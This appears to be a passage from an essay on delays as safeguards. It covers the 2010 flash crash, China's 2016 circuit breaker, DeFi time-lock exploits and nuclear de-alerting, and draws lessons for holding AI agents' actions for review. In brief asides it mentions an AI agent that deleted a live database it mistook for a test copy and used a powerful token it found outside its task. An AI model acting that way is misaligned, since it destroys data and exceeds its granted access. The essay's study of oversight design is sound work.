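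At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If the market traded 30,000 contracts in one minute, for example, the program would try to sell 2,700 in the next. Falling prices made other people and programs trade more, so the program sold faster just as buyers were becoming scarce.

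The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. The firms that normally buy from hurried sellers and resell shortly afterwards couldn't absorb that many. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, these firms' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, buyers' standing orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. The fund's program followed its instructions, and the fastest traders responded to prices as they had on the three days before, so this could happen without a malfunction.

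In the last part of the fall, the price dropped 12.75 points, or a little over 1%, in about half a second, according to Duffy (2010), who testified to the US Senate for CME. This set off a safeguard called Stop Logic. Many traders leave "stop orders", which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order. If a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini's price by more than six points, Stop Logic halts trading for five seconds. During the halt, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The market then reopens with an auction, as it does every morning.

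Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The E-mini's price stabilised and soon began to rise. Once the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies began to rise, it regained 543 points in about a minute and a half, according to the SEC.

Five seconds is too short for most people to do anything useful, but it was ten times as long as the half-second drop, so trading programs had time to cancel old orders and place new ones. The auction also made it safer to place a buy order, since the order would be matched with all the waiting sell orders at a single price instead of being filled immediately by the fastest seller.

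CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses on other exchanges. It had an interest in presenting its own safeguard as a success, and a single recovery isn't enough to show that the pause caused it. Prices may have become low enough to attract buyers. But the fund had sold fewer than half of its contracts when the halt began, so the end of its selling can't explain the recovery.

Trading in individual shares somewhat strengthens the case for the halt. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares, but other venues stayed open and orders moved there. CME Group gives the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares traded for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had reopened. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Slowing trading on one venue did little to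 protect a share that traded on several, just as Railway's undo window did not cover a deletion sent by another route.

Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades more than 60% off the market price. This was a kind of undo window, but it could cause problems for anyone who had already acted on a canceled trade. A trader who had bought shares for a cent and resold them could owe shares they no longer had.

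In June 2010 the SEC closed part of the gap between venues by requiring all US stock markets to halt a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). CME has since added longer pauses, including a two-minute stop in its US share-index futures if they move more than 3.5% within an hour overnight (CME Group, *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*).

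### China's circuit breaker, January 2016

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. China introduced one for its whole stock market on 1 January 2016, after the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, had lost 45% in three months of 2015. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the index moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

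Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. on Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the index was down 7% and the market had closed. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes sell orders piling up at a large brokerage as investors tried to get out before the full-day halt.

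On Thursday the halts came faster. The market opened at 9:30 and the index reached the first limit at 9:42. Trading resumed at 9:57, and the index hit the second limit at 9:58. The World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016) reports 14 minutes of actual trading that day.

The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes its spokesman, who denied that the circuit breaker was the main reason for the slump but conceded that it had done more harm than good. By then, share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

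Chinese investors had 15 minutes to think, 180 times as long as E-mini traders, so a shortage of time wasn't the problem. They used the pause to work out that they might soon be unable to sell.

### The magnet effect

Economists call this rush the magnet effect, because the price seems to be drawn towards the level that triggers the halt. Suppose an investor needs to sell some shares today and would normally spread the sales over several hours. Let p be the chance that a halt comes before the investor has finished, D the cost of being locked in, and c the extra cost of selling everything at once. Selling at once is the better choice if

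pD > c

If being locked in by a halt costs 4% of the shares' value and hurrying the sale costs 1%, the investor should hurry once the chance of a halt exceeds 25%. Each hurried sale lowers the price, which makes a halt more likely, so investors who were willing to wait may start selling too. Critics of de-alerting fear a similar re-alerting race, in which each side hurries to ready its missiles first.

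The inequality helps explain why the E-mini and Chinese halts turned out so differently. A trader loses almost nothing in a five-second lockout, so D was tiny in the E-mini. When Chinese trading resumed after the first halt, the index was two percentage points from a lockout that would last the rest of the day. Both p and D were high, and traders knew it. *Fortune* reports that analysts and investors thought the limits were too low and too close together.

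Jian and colleagues looked for the magnet effect in minute-by-minute prices of Chinese index futures. They counted "jumps", sudden price moves too large to be ordinary fluctuation, in the last ten trading days before the rule and the four days under it. They found differences between the two periods for CSI 300 futures.

| | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes observed | 2,700 | 624 |
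| Minutes with a jump | 13 (0.48%) | 10 (1.60%) |
| Average size of a jump | 0.08% | 0.21% |
| Contracts traded per minute | 52 | 81 |

Jumps also became more likely as the index approached the 5% limit. Each percentage point closer raised the chance of a jump in the next minute by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1.6%. Jian and colleagues found no such pattern before the rule. Demand for quick trades rose near the limit while the supply of standing orders stayed about the same, as one would expect if traders were hurrying.

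Other measures showed no magnet effect. Prices were no more likely to fall near the limit than far from it, and ordinary volatility didn't rise. For one of the three futures contracts in the study, even the link between jumps and the limit was too weak to distinguish from chance. The main result is based on ten jumps in four unusual days. Jian and colleagues also excluded the data after each 5% halt, so their figures don't cover the minutes when investors apparently rushed the most.

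Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found stronger effects in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, which uses a mathematical model to compare a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, volatility and trading rise sharply as the price nears the trigger, which makes a halt more likely. Their data supported these predictions. The circuit breaker also generally lowers share prices, according to an MIT Sloan summary. Its overall effect on investors can still be good or bad.

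*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines how market-wide trading halts in China interacted with daily price limits on individual shares. A share's price was pulled more strongly toward its upper limit when a market-wide halt was close. By one measure, the pull was six times as strong once the index came within 3% of the level that triggered a halt, though the evidence came from only a small group of shares.

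In 2025, Kim, Suardi and Zhao concluded in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the two days of halts had made share prices slower to reflect what investors know, and had contributed to volatility and speculation. The magnet effect is probably real, then, but how much of the January fall it caused remains uncertain, because investors had other reasons to sell and there is no way to observe the same week without the rule.

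### Beanstalk's day of warning

Blockchain services use a different kind of delay called a time lock, a fixed wait before an approved change to a program takes effect. A blockchain is a shared public record of transactions, and the programs on it, called smart contracts, run automatically and can hold money. In many of these services, holders of a special token vote on changes to the program, and approved changes are carried out automatically. The time lock gives people a chance to cancel a bad change or withdraw their money before it takes effect.

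Beanstalk, a service on the Ethereum blockchain, issued a digital coin meant to hold a steady value. An attacker emptied the service on 17 April 2022 at about 12:24 p.m. UTC. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the developers' statement, puts the theft at about $77 million, not counting Beanstalk's own coins. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* gives a total loss of about $182 million, which presumably includes those coins, and a profit of $76 million for the attacker.

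The attacker deposited coins to gain the right to make a proposal, then filed one that would transfer the service's assets. Under Beanstalk's emergency rules, a proposal could take effect after 24 hours if it had two-thirds of the votes. Once the 24 hours had passed, the attacker took out flash loans, including about $350 million in Dai, a digital coin that tracks the US dollar. A flash loan needs no security because it must be repaid within the transaction that grants it. In that single transaction, the attacker used the money to acquire votes, approved the proposal, ran it, took the assets and repaid the loans. Halborn's *Explained* reports that the borrowed money gave the attacker 79% of the votes.

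The proposal had been on a public blockchain for a day by then. It is unclear how easily a reader could have worked out what it would do, because the dangerous part was a program rather than a plain description. But an emergency proposal that nobody on the team had asked for was a reason to look closely. The developers shut off voting and paused the service as soon as they learned of the theft, and they could presumably have done so the day before.

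Beanstalk's delay was also in the wrong place. It began when the attacker filed the proposal, while they had few votes and it looked unlikely to pass. The vote and the theft happened in the same transaction, so there was no time to react once it became clear that one person could approve the proposal alone.

A one-day delay after the vote would have given everyone time to see that a newcomer had just forced through an emergency change. If the program had also recounted the votes at the end of that day, the attack would have failed even if nobody had been watching, because the borrowed money would have been gone. *Faramesh* applies the same remedy to agents by testing a held action again before releasing it.

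An audit by the security firm Omniscia before launch apparently didn't help either. Omniscia said afterwards that the version of Beanstalk's code in use was different from the one it had examined. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the developers disputed Omniscia's account.

### Compound's slow repair

Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, had a much longer delay and still lost tens of millions of dollars, in a loss that began with a mistake rather than an attack. Compound rewarded its users with a token called COMP. On 29 September 2021 it adopted Proposal 62, a change to those rewards that, according to Compound, token holders had approved by 729,781 votes to none. The new code contained a bug that let some users claim far too much COMP.

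The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported the problem the same evening and noted that users' deposits were safe. Detection therefore took hours at most. Repairing the bug took much longer because every change needed a review, a vote and a time lock, a process that Blockworks says took at least seven days. The process was meant to stop anyone from rushing in malicious code and to keep the company that had built Compound from running it alone.

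About $70 million was gone by 1 October, according to CoinMarketCap's *Compound’s $150M Bug Fixed But Two-Day Wait Remains*. Much of that loss was probably unavoidable, since writing and testing a careful repair could easily have taken two days even without a mandatory wait. But while the repair was pending, somebody triggered a transfer of another $68.8 million from the reservoir where Compound kept its undistributed COMP into the faulty contract, exposing that money to the same bug. Crypto News Australia's *DeFi Protocol Compound Finance Looks to Restore Confidence by Passing Repair Bug* blames a malicious party.

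The repair, Proposal 64, passed unanimously on 7 October. It then had to wait another two days, according to a Compound Labs post quoted by ForkLog, while up to $43 million was still at risk. So at least ten days passed between the faulty change and its repair.

Estimates of the final loss differ. ForkLog gives $82 million, and Tally, which writes about blockchain voting, counts 280,000 COMP. *Compound Finance Passes Proposal to Fix COMP Distribution Bug* (Young, 2021) reports that many users returned tokens they had wrongly received. The net loss was therefore smaller than the amount wrongly distributed.

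Proposal 62 had gone through the same process as the repair. Token holders had days to find the bug before the change took effect, and no one voted against it. The delay did not prevent the error, and it then postponed the fix.

The delay did give people time to catch one bad change. Proposal 63, the first attempted fix, would have switched off all COMP rewards until somebody found a better solution. While it was pending, people noticed that it would break several outside services that relied on claiming COMP, and its proposer cancelled it after the vote. A faster process would have stopped the leak sooner but damaged those services.

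### Weighing errors against repairs

The simple model in the first section assumed that every hour of waiting costs the same. The Compound case shows that waiting can cost far more for a few changes than for the rest. Suppose that out of every 100 changes, one is harmful and would cost $80 million, and two are urgent repairs to faults that lose $5 million a day. People take two days on average to notice a harmful change, and can always cancel it once they do. These figures are invented to illustrate how a longer delay gives people more time to cancel harmful changes but also prolongs the losses from faults awaiting repair.

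| Wait before every change | Harmful changes caught | Loss prevented | Loss while repairs wait | Net benefit per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 39% | $31 million | $10 million | $21 million |
| 3 days | 78% | $62 million | $30 million | $32 million |
| 7 days | 97% | $78 million | $70 million | $8 million |
| 10 days | 99% | $79 million | $100 million | −$21 million |

With a seven-day wait, people catch nearly every harmful change here, but the wait is worth only a quarter as much as a three-day wait. People find most of the errors they will find in the first few days, while faults awaiting repair keep losing money at the same rate.

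An emergency route that lets urgent repairs through quickly will also let through anything an attacker can pass off as one. Beanstalk had such a route, and the attacker used it. It is safer to let someone stop activity immediately while every other change still waits. If Compound had been able to suspend payments from the faulty contract within an hour of the first report, it could have spent a week on the repair. In the invented example, the loss while repairs wait would fall from $70 million to about $400,000.

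A power that can only stop things is much less dangerous in the wrong hands than a power to change them, because a thief can't use it to take money. It can still do damage, as the fate of Proposal 63 shows. Stopping all rewards would have hurt services that had done nothing wrong. A stop should therefore cover as little as possible and expire unless people vote to renew it.

### Time locks in 2026

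Several recent thefts hit services that had no time lock. Bitcoinist describes one in which an attacker took about $1.58 million from a service called Token of Power by making a proposal, voting for it and carrying it out in a single block. A block is a batch of transactions that are added to the blockchain at once, so nobody had a chance to object.

Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, lost about $280 million in April, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). To win the trust of people who worked on Drift, the attackers posed as a trading firm, met contributors at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own money, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*. They eventually obtained what amounted to open-ended approval from the small council that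 held administrative powers. They used it to make a worthless token count as security for loans and to remove withdrawal limits, then took out real assets in 31 rapid withdrawals.

Contract Rescue's *Drift Incident on Solana* cites reports that two of five council members could approve a change and that no time lock applied. If so, a delay of even a day would have left two suspicious changes, the worthless token and the missing limits, publicly visible before they took effect. It would also have given the council members time to notice that they had authorised something they didn't intend.

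Term Finance, another lending service, did have a time lock, but an attacker turned it off. Term lost about $8.5 million on 23 August, even though proposals faced a seven-day delay and lenders could veto them, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026). Evidently no veto stopped the proposal. defiprime's *Term Finance* reports that the lock held each queued transaction for 608,400 seconds, or seven days and one hour, and that the first of the malicious proposal's 17 actions set this delay to zero. The actions that moved the money then went through in the same block.

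A check of the setting one block earlier would have shown the full seven-day delay. The flaw was that the command to shorten the delay was not itself delayed. A time lock should apply to changes to its own settings, so that a reduction from seven days to zero takes effect only after seven days. The same rule would suit delays on AI agents' actions.

We can't tell from these thefts how often time locks succeed, because cancelled proposals, like deletions reversed in time, get little news coverage. Attackers may also prefer services without a lock, so a simple comparison of losses could make locks look more effective than they are.

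### How AI agents differ

During the E-mini's five-second halt, everyone in the market could see that the price had fallen, and anyone who thought it had fallen too far could make money by buying. Thousands of traders and programs therefore had a reason to use the pause. An agent's pending action usually lacks this advantage. When an agent queues a database for deletion, perhaps one employee can see the entry, and that employee earns nothing extra by reading it carefully. Beanstalk's proposal is a closer comparison, because apparently nobody was responsible for checking it, even though everyone could see it.

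An agent's owner could copy some of the market's advantage by warning whoever would suffer from the mistake. For a pending deletion, that means notifying the team whose service uses the data as well as the agents' administrator. The team is more likely than the administrator to recognise the database and has a stronger reason to object.

The magnet effect is less of a threat if the delay is constant, because nobody gains by hurrying when every deletion waits an hour. Investors in China rushed because they could see a limit approaching. A company might create a similar limit by letting its agents make 100 deletions a day and holding any more until the next morning. People would then have a reason to tell their agents to start early, even if they weren't sure what to delete.

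A fund that had set its program to sell "without regard to price" did not benefit from a pause unless somebody changed the instructions. An AI agent that resumes after a halt with the same plan will also carry on as before unless it first rechecks the situation.

Companies can also avoid the delayed-repair problem more easily than Compound could. Compound's developers had deliberately given up the power to change the program on their own and could not take it back in an emergency. A company that delays its agents' actions can normally let an engineer make an urgent repair by hand. This exception is safe only if the agents can't use the engineer's credentials, but the PocketOS agent found a powerful token in a file unrelated to its task.

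## Taking nuclear missiles off alert: the proposal and the evidence for it

De-alerting nuclear forces makes them take longer to launch, which puts time between a decision and an irreversible action. An undo window wouldn't work because, as NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group) points out, nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. De-alerting is mainly meant to stop a government from launching its missiles when its sensors wrongly report an attack.

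### Why some missiles can launch within minutes

A missile in a silo can't move, and the other side knows where it is. If enemy warheads are on their way, a government that wants to use the missile has to launch it before they land. Launching on sensor reports alone is called launch on warning. To preserve that option, the United States keeps its silo missiles armed, fuelled and aimed, so that they launch as soon as a crew sends a short computer signal. Its submarine missiles are nearly as ready, though this is less necessary because a submarine at sea is hard to find.

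According to *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012), another reason the US keeps warheads on alert is that its war plans also call for destroying an enemy's forces before the enemy can use them. Retaliation alone, they argue, would not require hundreds of warheads on alert.

They quote a timeline from Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons. The timeline describes what happens if a warning comes without any preparation. The commission that produced the timeline included General James Cartwright, who commanded US nuclear forces from 2004 to 2007.

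| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Warning staff report whether the attack looks real | 3 minutes |
| Commanders brief the president on the options | As little as 30 seconds |
| The president decides | At most 12 minutes |
| Crews launch missiles from silos | 2 minutes |
| Crews launch missiles from submarines | 12 minutes |

The steps for a silo missile add up to 17 and a half minutes, and a missile takes up to half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. Global Zero wanted to show that the deadlines are too short, and its figures are limits rather than averages, but nobody disputes that the time is short.

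About 2,100 US, Russian, British and French warheads were on high alert at the start of 2026, more than half of the roughly 3,900 deployed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates 2,100 to 2,200, all on ballistic missiles and nearly all Russian or American. China and India may also have begun to put a few warheads on high alert at times.

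The American share includes about 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos, which crews can fire within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. Most of the rest are on submarines at sea. In 2012, Kristensen and McKinzie put the worldwide total at about 1,940, so the total has apparently not fallen since then. Both figures are estimates, and the treaty that made the United States and Russia exchange data on their forces expired in February 2026.

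### Three premises

Warning systems sometimes report attacks that aren't happening. Advocates of de-alerting assume that a short deadline makes a government more likely to act on such a report, and that a longer launch time would let people find the error before launching.

There is plenty of evidence of false warnings. In the United States, NORAD, the command that runs the warning systems, holds a "missile display conference" when one set of sensors reports a possible launch. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) lists yearly totals of between 43 and 255 for 1977 to 1983. These add up to 999 conferences, or about one every two and a half days. Only six alarms in those years seem to have reached the next level, a "threat assessment conference". No alarm is known to have reached the level after that, at which the president joins.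 NORAD has not released such figures since the mid-1980s, so the current rate is unknown.

The effect of a deadline is harder to establish, because no government has ever launched on a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues estimate how often an alarm would still be unresolved when time ran out. If staff take y minutes on average to resolve an alarm and the leader has w minutes to decide, the share still unresolved at the deadline is

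e^(−w/y)

This is the same curve as in the simple model of agents' errors, with detection time measured in minutes. Barrett and colleagues take the average detection time to be between one and six minutes, most likely 3.5. Their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives a best guess for the decision time in each kind of apparent attack during a crisis. Combining these estimates gives the following shares.

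| Apparent attack | Time to decide | False alarms still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| On the United States, by land-based missiles | 20 minutes | 0.3% |
| On Russia, by land-based missiles | 16 minutes | 1% |
| On the United States, by a submarine close to the coast | 3 minutes | 40% |
| On Russia, by a submarine close to the coast | Almost none | Nearly all |

If these guesses are roughly right, staff can resolve almost every false report of a distant launch in time, and most of the danger comes from reports of a nearby launch. Barrett and colleagues had no data to check the shape of the curve, and an alarm with an unfamiliar cause could easily take longer to resolve than the formula implies. But a leader who faces an unresolved alarm can still decide not to launch.

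There is a serious objection to the idea that a longer launch time gives people longer to think. Keith Payne, one of the main architects of the 2001 US nuclear policy review, told Congress in 2012 that silo missiles give the president the most time to consider options because they are prompt. If F is the flight time of the incoming missiles, a the time needed to detect and assess them, and ℓ the time needed to launch a response, the president has

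F − a − ℓ

minutes to decide. If launching took ten minutes instead of two, the president's 12 minutes would shrink to four.

Payne is therefore right that a short delay would make a hasty decision more likely as long as the president still hoped to launch before the warheads landed, so a ten-minute delay would be worse than none. A delay clearly longer than the warheads' flight time, such as one day, would remove the danger of launching on a false alarm. The president would have no deadline to beat, because launching before impact would be impossible, and everyone would know whether the attack was real by the time the missiles were ready. Opponents object that such a delay would leave the silos exposed and could set off a race to put missiles back on alert in a crisis.

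### What stopped the known false alarms

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reviews the Soviet and Russian cases in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). The table also includes the two best-known American cases.

| Alarm | Cause | Time to resolve | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, January 1978 | A commander ran training data on a live computer to impress a visiting official | Called off about seven minutes before the projected impact | A higher command centre cancelled it |
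| United States, November 1979 | Data from an exercise reached live displays | About six minutes | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| United States, June 1980 | A faulty chip put false missile counts into messages | A few minutes | The sensors showed no missiles, and the counts made no sense |
| Soviet Union, September 1983 | Satellite software misread a signal in difficult light | Minutes | The satellite's picture showed no launch |
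| Russia, January 1995 | Norway launched a large research rocket | Uncertain, probably minutes | The rocket's path led away from Russia |

In response to the American alarms, fighter aircraft took off in 1979 and bomber crews started their engines in 1980. In both cases, staff had time to compare the warning with the original sensor data and find the error before anyone asked the president for a decision.

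The most famous false alarm came on the night of 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, which seemed to be working. But the visual picture showed nothing. Petrov also thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and knew the system was still unreliable, so he reported a false alarm. In the standard account, this prevented a nuclear war.

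Podvig considers that an exaggeration. The first alarm apparently went automatically to the General Staff, as earlier alarms had, and there is no evidence that anyone there was about to treat it as real. Petrov's report helped, but others would probably have recognised the error without it.

Soviet procedure also left several steps between an alarm and a launch. In peacetime, the equipment could not carry a launch order. If an alarm seemed credible, the leaders could issue a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a later order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could order a launch only after this confirmation, and they could still decide against it.

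This was a form of staged commitment. The Soviet Union could wait because it planned to retaliate with whatever weapons survived an attack. Under the assumptions in one document that Podvig cites, only about 15% of its mobile launchers would survive, but those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

He also doubts the popular account of 1995, in which Russia's leaders came close to launching their missiles. Norway had announced its rocket launch in advance, but the radar operators probably never received the notice. The day after the launch, President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for consulting military leaders and authorising a launch. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed this, and there is some evidence that officials only showed him how the terminal worked, the day after the rocket flew. Even if Yeltsin did use it, the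 most he could have done was issue the preliminary command, and there is no account of him doing so.

Podvig's evidence comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because hardly any documents are available. It is still better than the evidence for the dramatic versions. But Russian practice may have changed. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and in 2024 Russia extended this to a massive attack by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects the basic procedure remains the same, but warns that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

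These cases strongly support the first premise and give some support to the third, since each alarm was found to be false within minutes. They provide little evidence on whether deadlines cause mistakes, because as far as anyone knows, no deadline passed with an alarm unresolved. They are also a biased sample, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to write a careful review of it.

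Another reason the alarms did no harm is that people distrusted the machines. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, because the others recognised the order as a mistake. A more reliable warning system would produce fewer false alarms, but people might be quicker to believe the ones that remained.

### Estimating the yearly risk

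Barrett and colleagues tried to put a number on the chance that the United States or Russia will launch because of a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out which combinations of smaller failures would cause a disaster. For each type of false alarm i, they multiply its yearly rate, x_i, by the probabilities, p_ij, of everything else that must go wrong, and then add up the results:

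yearly rate = Σ_i (x_i × p_i1 × p_i2 × …)

For example, suppose there is one serious false alarm a year, one in 50 such alarms reaches a leader as a credible attack, and leaders launch in a third of those cases. The rate of launches on false alarms is then 1 × 0.02 × 0.33, or about 0.7% a year.

Nobody knows the true values of the inputs, so Barrett and colleagues gave each one a range and ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. They did this once assuming that a leader might launch even in calm periods, and once assuming that a leader could launch only in a crisis. The figures below come from their June 2013 preprint.

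| Chance of a mistaken launch per year | Possible at any time | Possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Range covering 90% of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom, and the top of the second is 5,000 times the bottom. Much of this spread comes from uncertainty about how likely a leader who believes an attack is under way is to launch. This has never happened, so there is no data on it. For a crisis, Barrett and colleagues treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

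For calm periods they had one case, the 1995 rocket, which they counted as a leader considering a launch and deciding against it. From this case, their formula gives an average launch probability of one in three. If Podvig is right that Yeltsin probably never faced such a decision, the case should not count. But dropping it would raise this part of the estimate to one in two, because they counted it as an example of restraint. The figure is hard to put much trust in because it depends so heavily on a single disputed event.

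The time available to decide is another major source of uncertainty. It depends on whether the apparent attack comes from a distant silo or a nearby submarine, and Barrett and colleagues again allowed any split between the two. The number of serious alarms per year also matters a lot, and the data on it are more than forty years old.

History rules out only the highest values for the yearly risk. At 7%, the chance of getting through the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 without a mistaken launch would have been about 7%. At the median of 0.9%, it would have been about 72%, so the absence of a mistaken launch is weak evidence about whether the median is right.

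The model also assumes that Russia would respond to warnings much as the United States would. If Russia would instead wait for explosions before launching, as Podvig thinks the Soviet Union would have, roughly half of the estimated risk disappears. The remaining risk could still be far too high, because such a war might kill hundreds of millions of people.

Barrett and colleagues then tested two ways of reducing the risk. In one, both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed that the other was doing so. The median estimate of the risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. This supports the idea that decision time matters, though the result follows from the curve they assumed for how long alarms take to resolve.

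The other measure, which Podvig had suggested, is for each country to take its forces off alert part of the time without revealing when. If both did so half the time, the median would fall to about 0.5%. Barrett and colleagues had assumed that a false alarm could not cause a launch while forces were off alert, so this result follows mostly from that assumption. The model is more useful for comparing such measures than for estimating how likely a war is.

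### How to add hours or weeks

Most de-alerting proposals involve a physical change that people have to reverse by hand. The time needed to reverse two of the measures below depends mainly on how many crews are available, so the figures for those two are rough estimates.

| Measure | What crews must do before launch | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| Removing warheads and storing them centrally | Bring each warhead back and refit it | Days to weeks |
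| Disabling a part in each missile | Visit each silo and restore the part | Hours to days |
| Blocking the silo doors | Clear heavy material from each door | Hours to days |
| Keeping submarines at sea at lower readiness | Restore the submarine to full readiness | Days |

The first missiles in silos can be ready to launch long before the last. If 20 crews each need two hours per silo, including travel, the first 20 missiles would be ready after two hours and all 400 after 40 hours. Two hours is longer than an enemy missile's flight, so even the first missiles could not be launched on a false alarm. Storing the warheads away from the missiles gives a much larger margin, and outsiders can check this more easily than they can check that a part has been disabled.

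Eugene Habiger, who commanded US nuclear forces from 1996 to 1998, argued after retiring that de-alerting is a political decision and that technical problems do not prevent it. Several governments have taken other nuclear weapons off alert, as Kristensen and McKinzie describe.

In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush ordered all US strategic bombers off alert, after which crews would need a few days to load nuclear weapons onto them. The Soviet Union soon responded by putting its bombers' weapons in storage. In 1998, Britain announced that its submarine on patrol would normally need days of notice before firing, compared with a few minutes during the Cold War. The FAS count still includes British warheads among those on high alert, so "on alert" does not always mean ready within minutes.

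NATO also lengthened the readiness time of its nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe, from minutes to weeks in 1995 and from weeks to months in 2002. The bombs stayed in vaults beneath the aircraft shelters, so planning and training probably account for much of that time.

A well-publicised 1994 agreement did much less. The United States and Russia agreed to aim their missiles at the open ocean in normal times, which would make an accidental launch less harmful. But crews could restore the real targets within minutes, so the agreement did nothing to stop a leader from launching on a false alarm. US Strategic Command accepted it partly because it did not affect the ability to fight a war.

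Kristensen and McKinzie conclude that none of the earlier steps proved destabilising, which is good evidence that governments can lengthen launch times without immediate trouble. However, most of the steps came when relations between Russia and the West were unusually good, and Russia and the United States still kept many long-range missiles ready to launch. Britain's submarine can wait for days because it is hard to find, whereas a missile in a silo is an easier target. No country that relies on silo missiles for launch on warning has yet taken all of them off alert.

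### What carries over to AI agents

Agents misread their situation much as warning systems do. The PocketOS agent mistook a live database for a test copy, and the 1979 alarm began when computers displayed an exercise as a real attack. But NORAD's computers could only report an attack, and people had to decide what to do. An agent can act on its own mistake, so nobody has the chance to question it first, as Petrov questioned his alarm, unless a designer builds in that step.

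The deadline for launching missiles before an enemy destroys them mostly doesn't apply to AI agents. No enemy would have destroyed the database if the PocketOS agent had waited a day. Most deletions, payments and emails can wait for hours with little harm, so a delay is easier to justify for them than for missiles. Agents that trade, or that defend a network against an attack in progress, are exceptions.

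However, waiting is less likely to expose an agent's error than a false report of a missile attack. The report is proved false within about half an hour, when no warheads arrive, but a mistaken deletion in a queue looks the same after a day as after a minute. Li's delayed payments were closer to the nuclear case because they eventually appeared in the records, but most pending actions produce no such signal.

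NORAD also has trained staff whose job is to examine each alarm, and in the years with published figures they examined an average of one every two and a half days. A reviewer at a company may face hundreds of actions held for review each day. The few minutes it took to resolve the nuclear alarms are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a company would notice an agent's mistake.

The delay on a stored warhead is physical, because someone has to put the warhead back on the missile. No one can cancel that delay with a single command, the way the attacker at Term Finance cancelled a seven-day wait. A company could get some of that protection by keeping the key for its most destructive actions on a device in a locked drawer, so that a person has to fetch it.

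## Whether de-alerting would invite attack

If crews needed two hours to restore the first de-alerted missile and 40 hours to restore the last, an enemy that attacked in between would find most of the missiles still disabled. Opponents of de-alerting think this weakness could tempt a government to strike first. They also fear that de-alerting would set off a race to put missiles back on alert.

### The objection

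In *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, written for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, Bailey and Barish (1998) argued at length that de-alerting could invite attack. An aggressor could keep a few weapons hidden, or return its own to alert unexpectedly fast, and then destroy its opponent's missiles before crews had made them ready. Storing the warheads from hundreds of missiles in a few depots would make this easier, because a handful of enemy weapons might destroy them all.

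In a crisis, both governments would have reason to re-alert quickly. When one begins, the other can't tell whether it is taking a precaution or preparing to attack, so it begins too. Both know that whichever finishes first could strike before the other can retaliate in full. Bailey and Barish expect countries to practise re-alerting quickly even in peacetime, perhaps sacrificing safety for speed. They also think the United States might hesitate to re-alert because doing so would look provocative, and that an enemy could exploit that hesitation.

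Kristensen and McKinzie object that this analysis seems to assume only the United States would de-alert. The objection is only partly fair, because an opponent who agreed to de-alert and then cheated would pose much the same problem.

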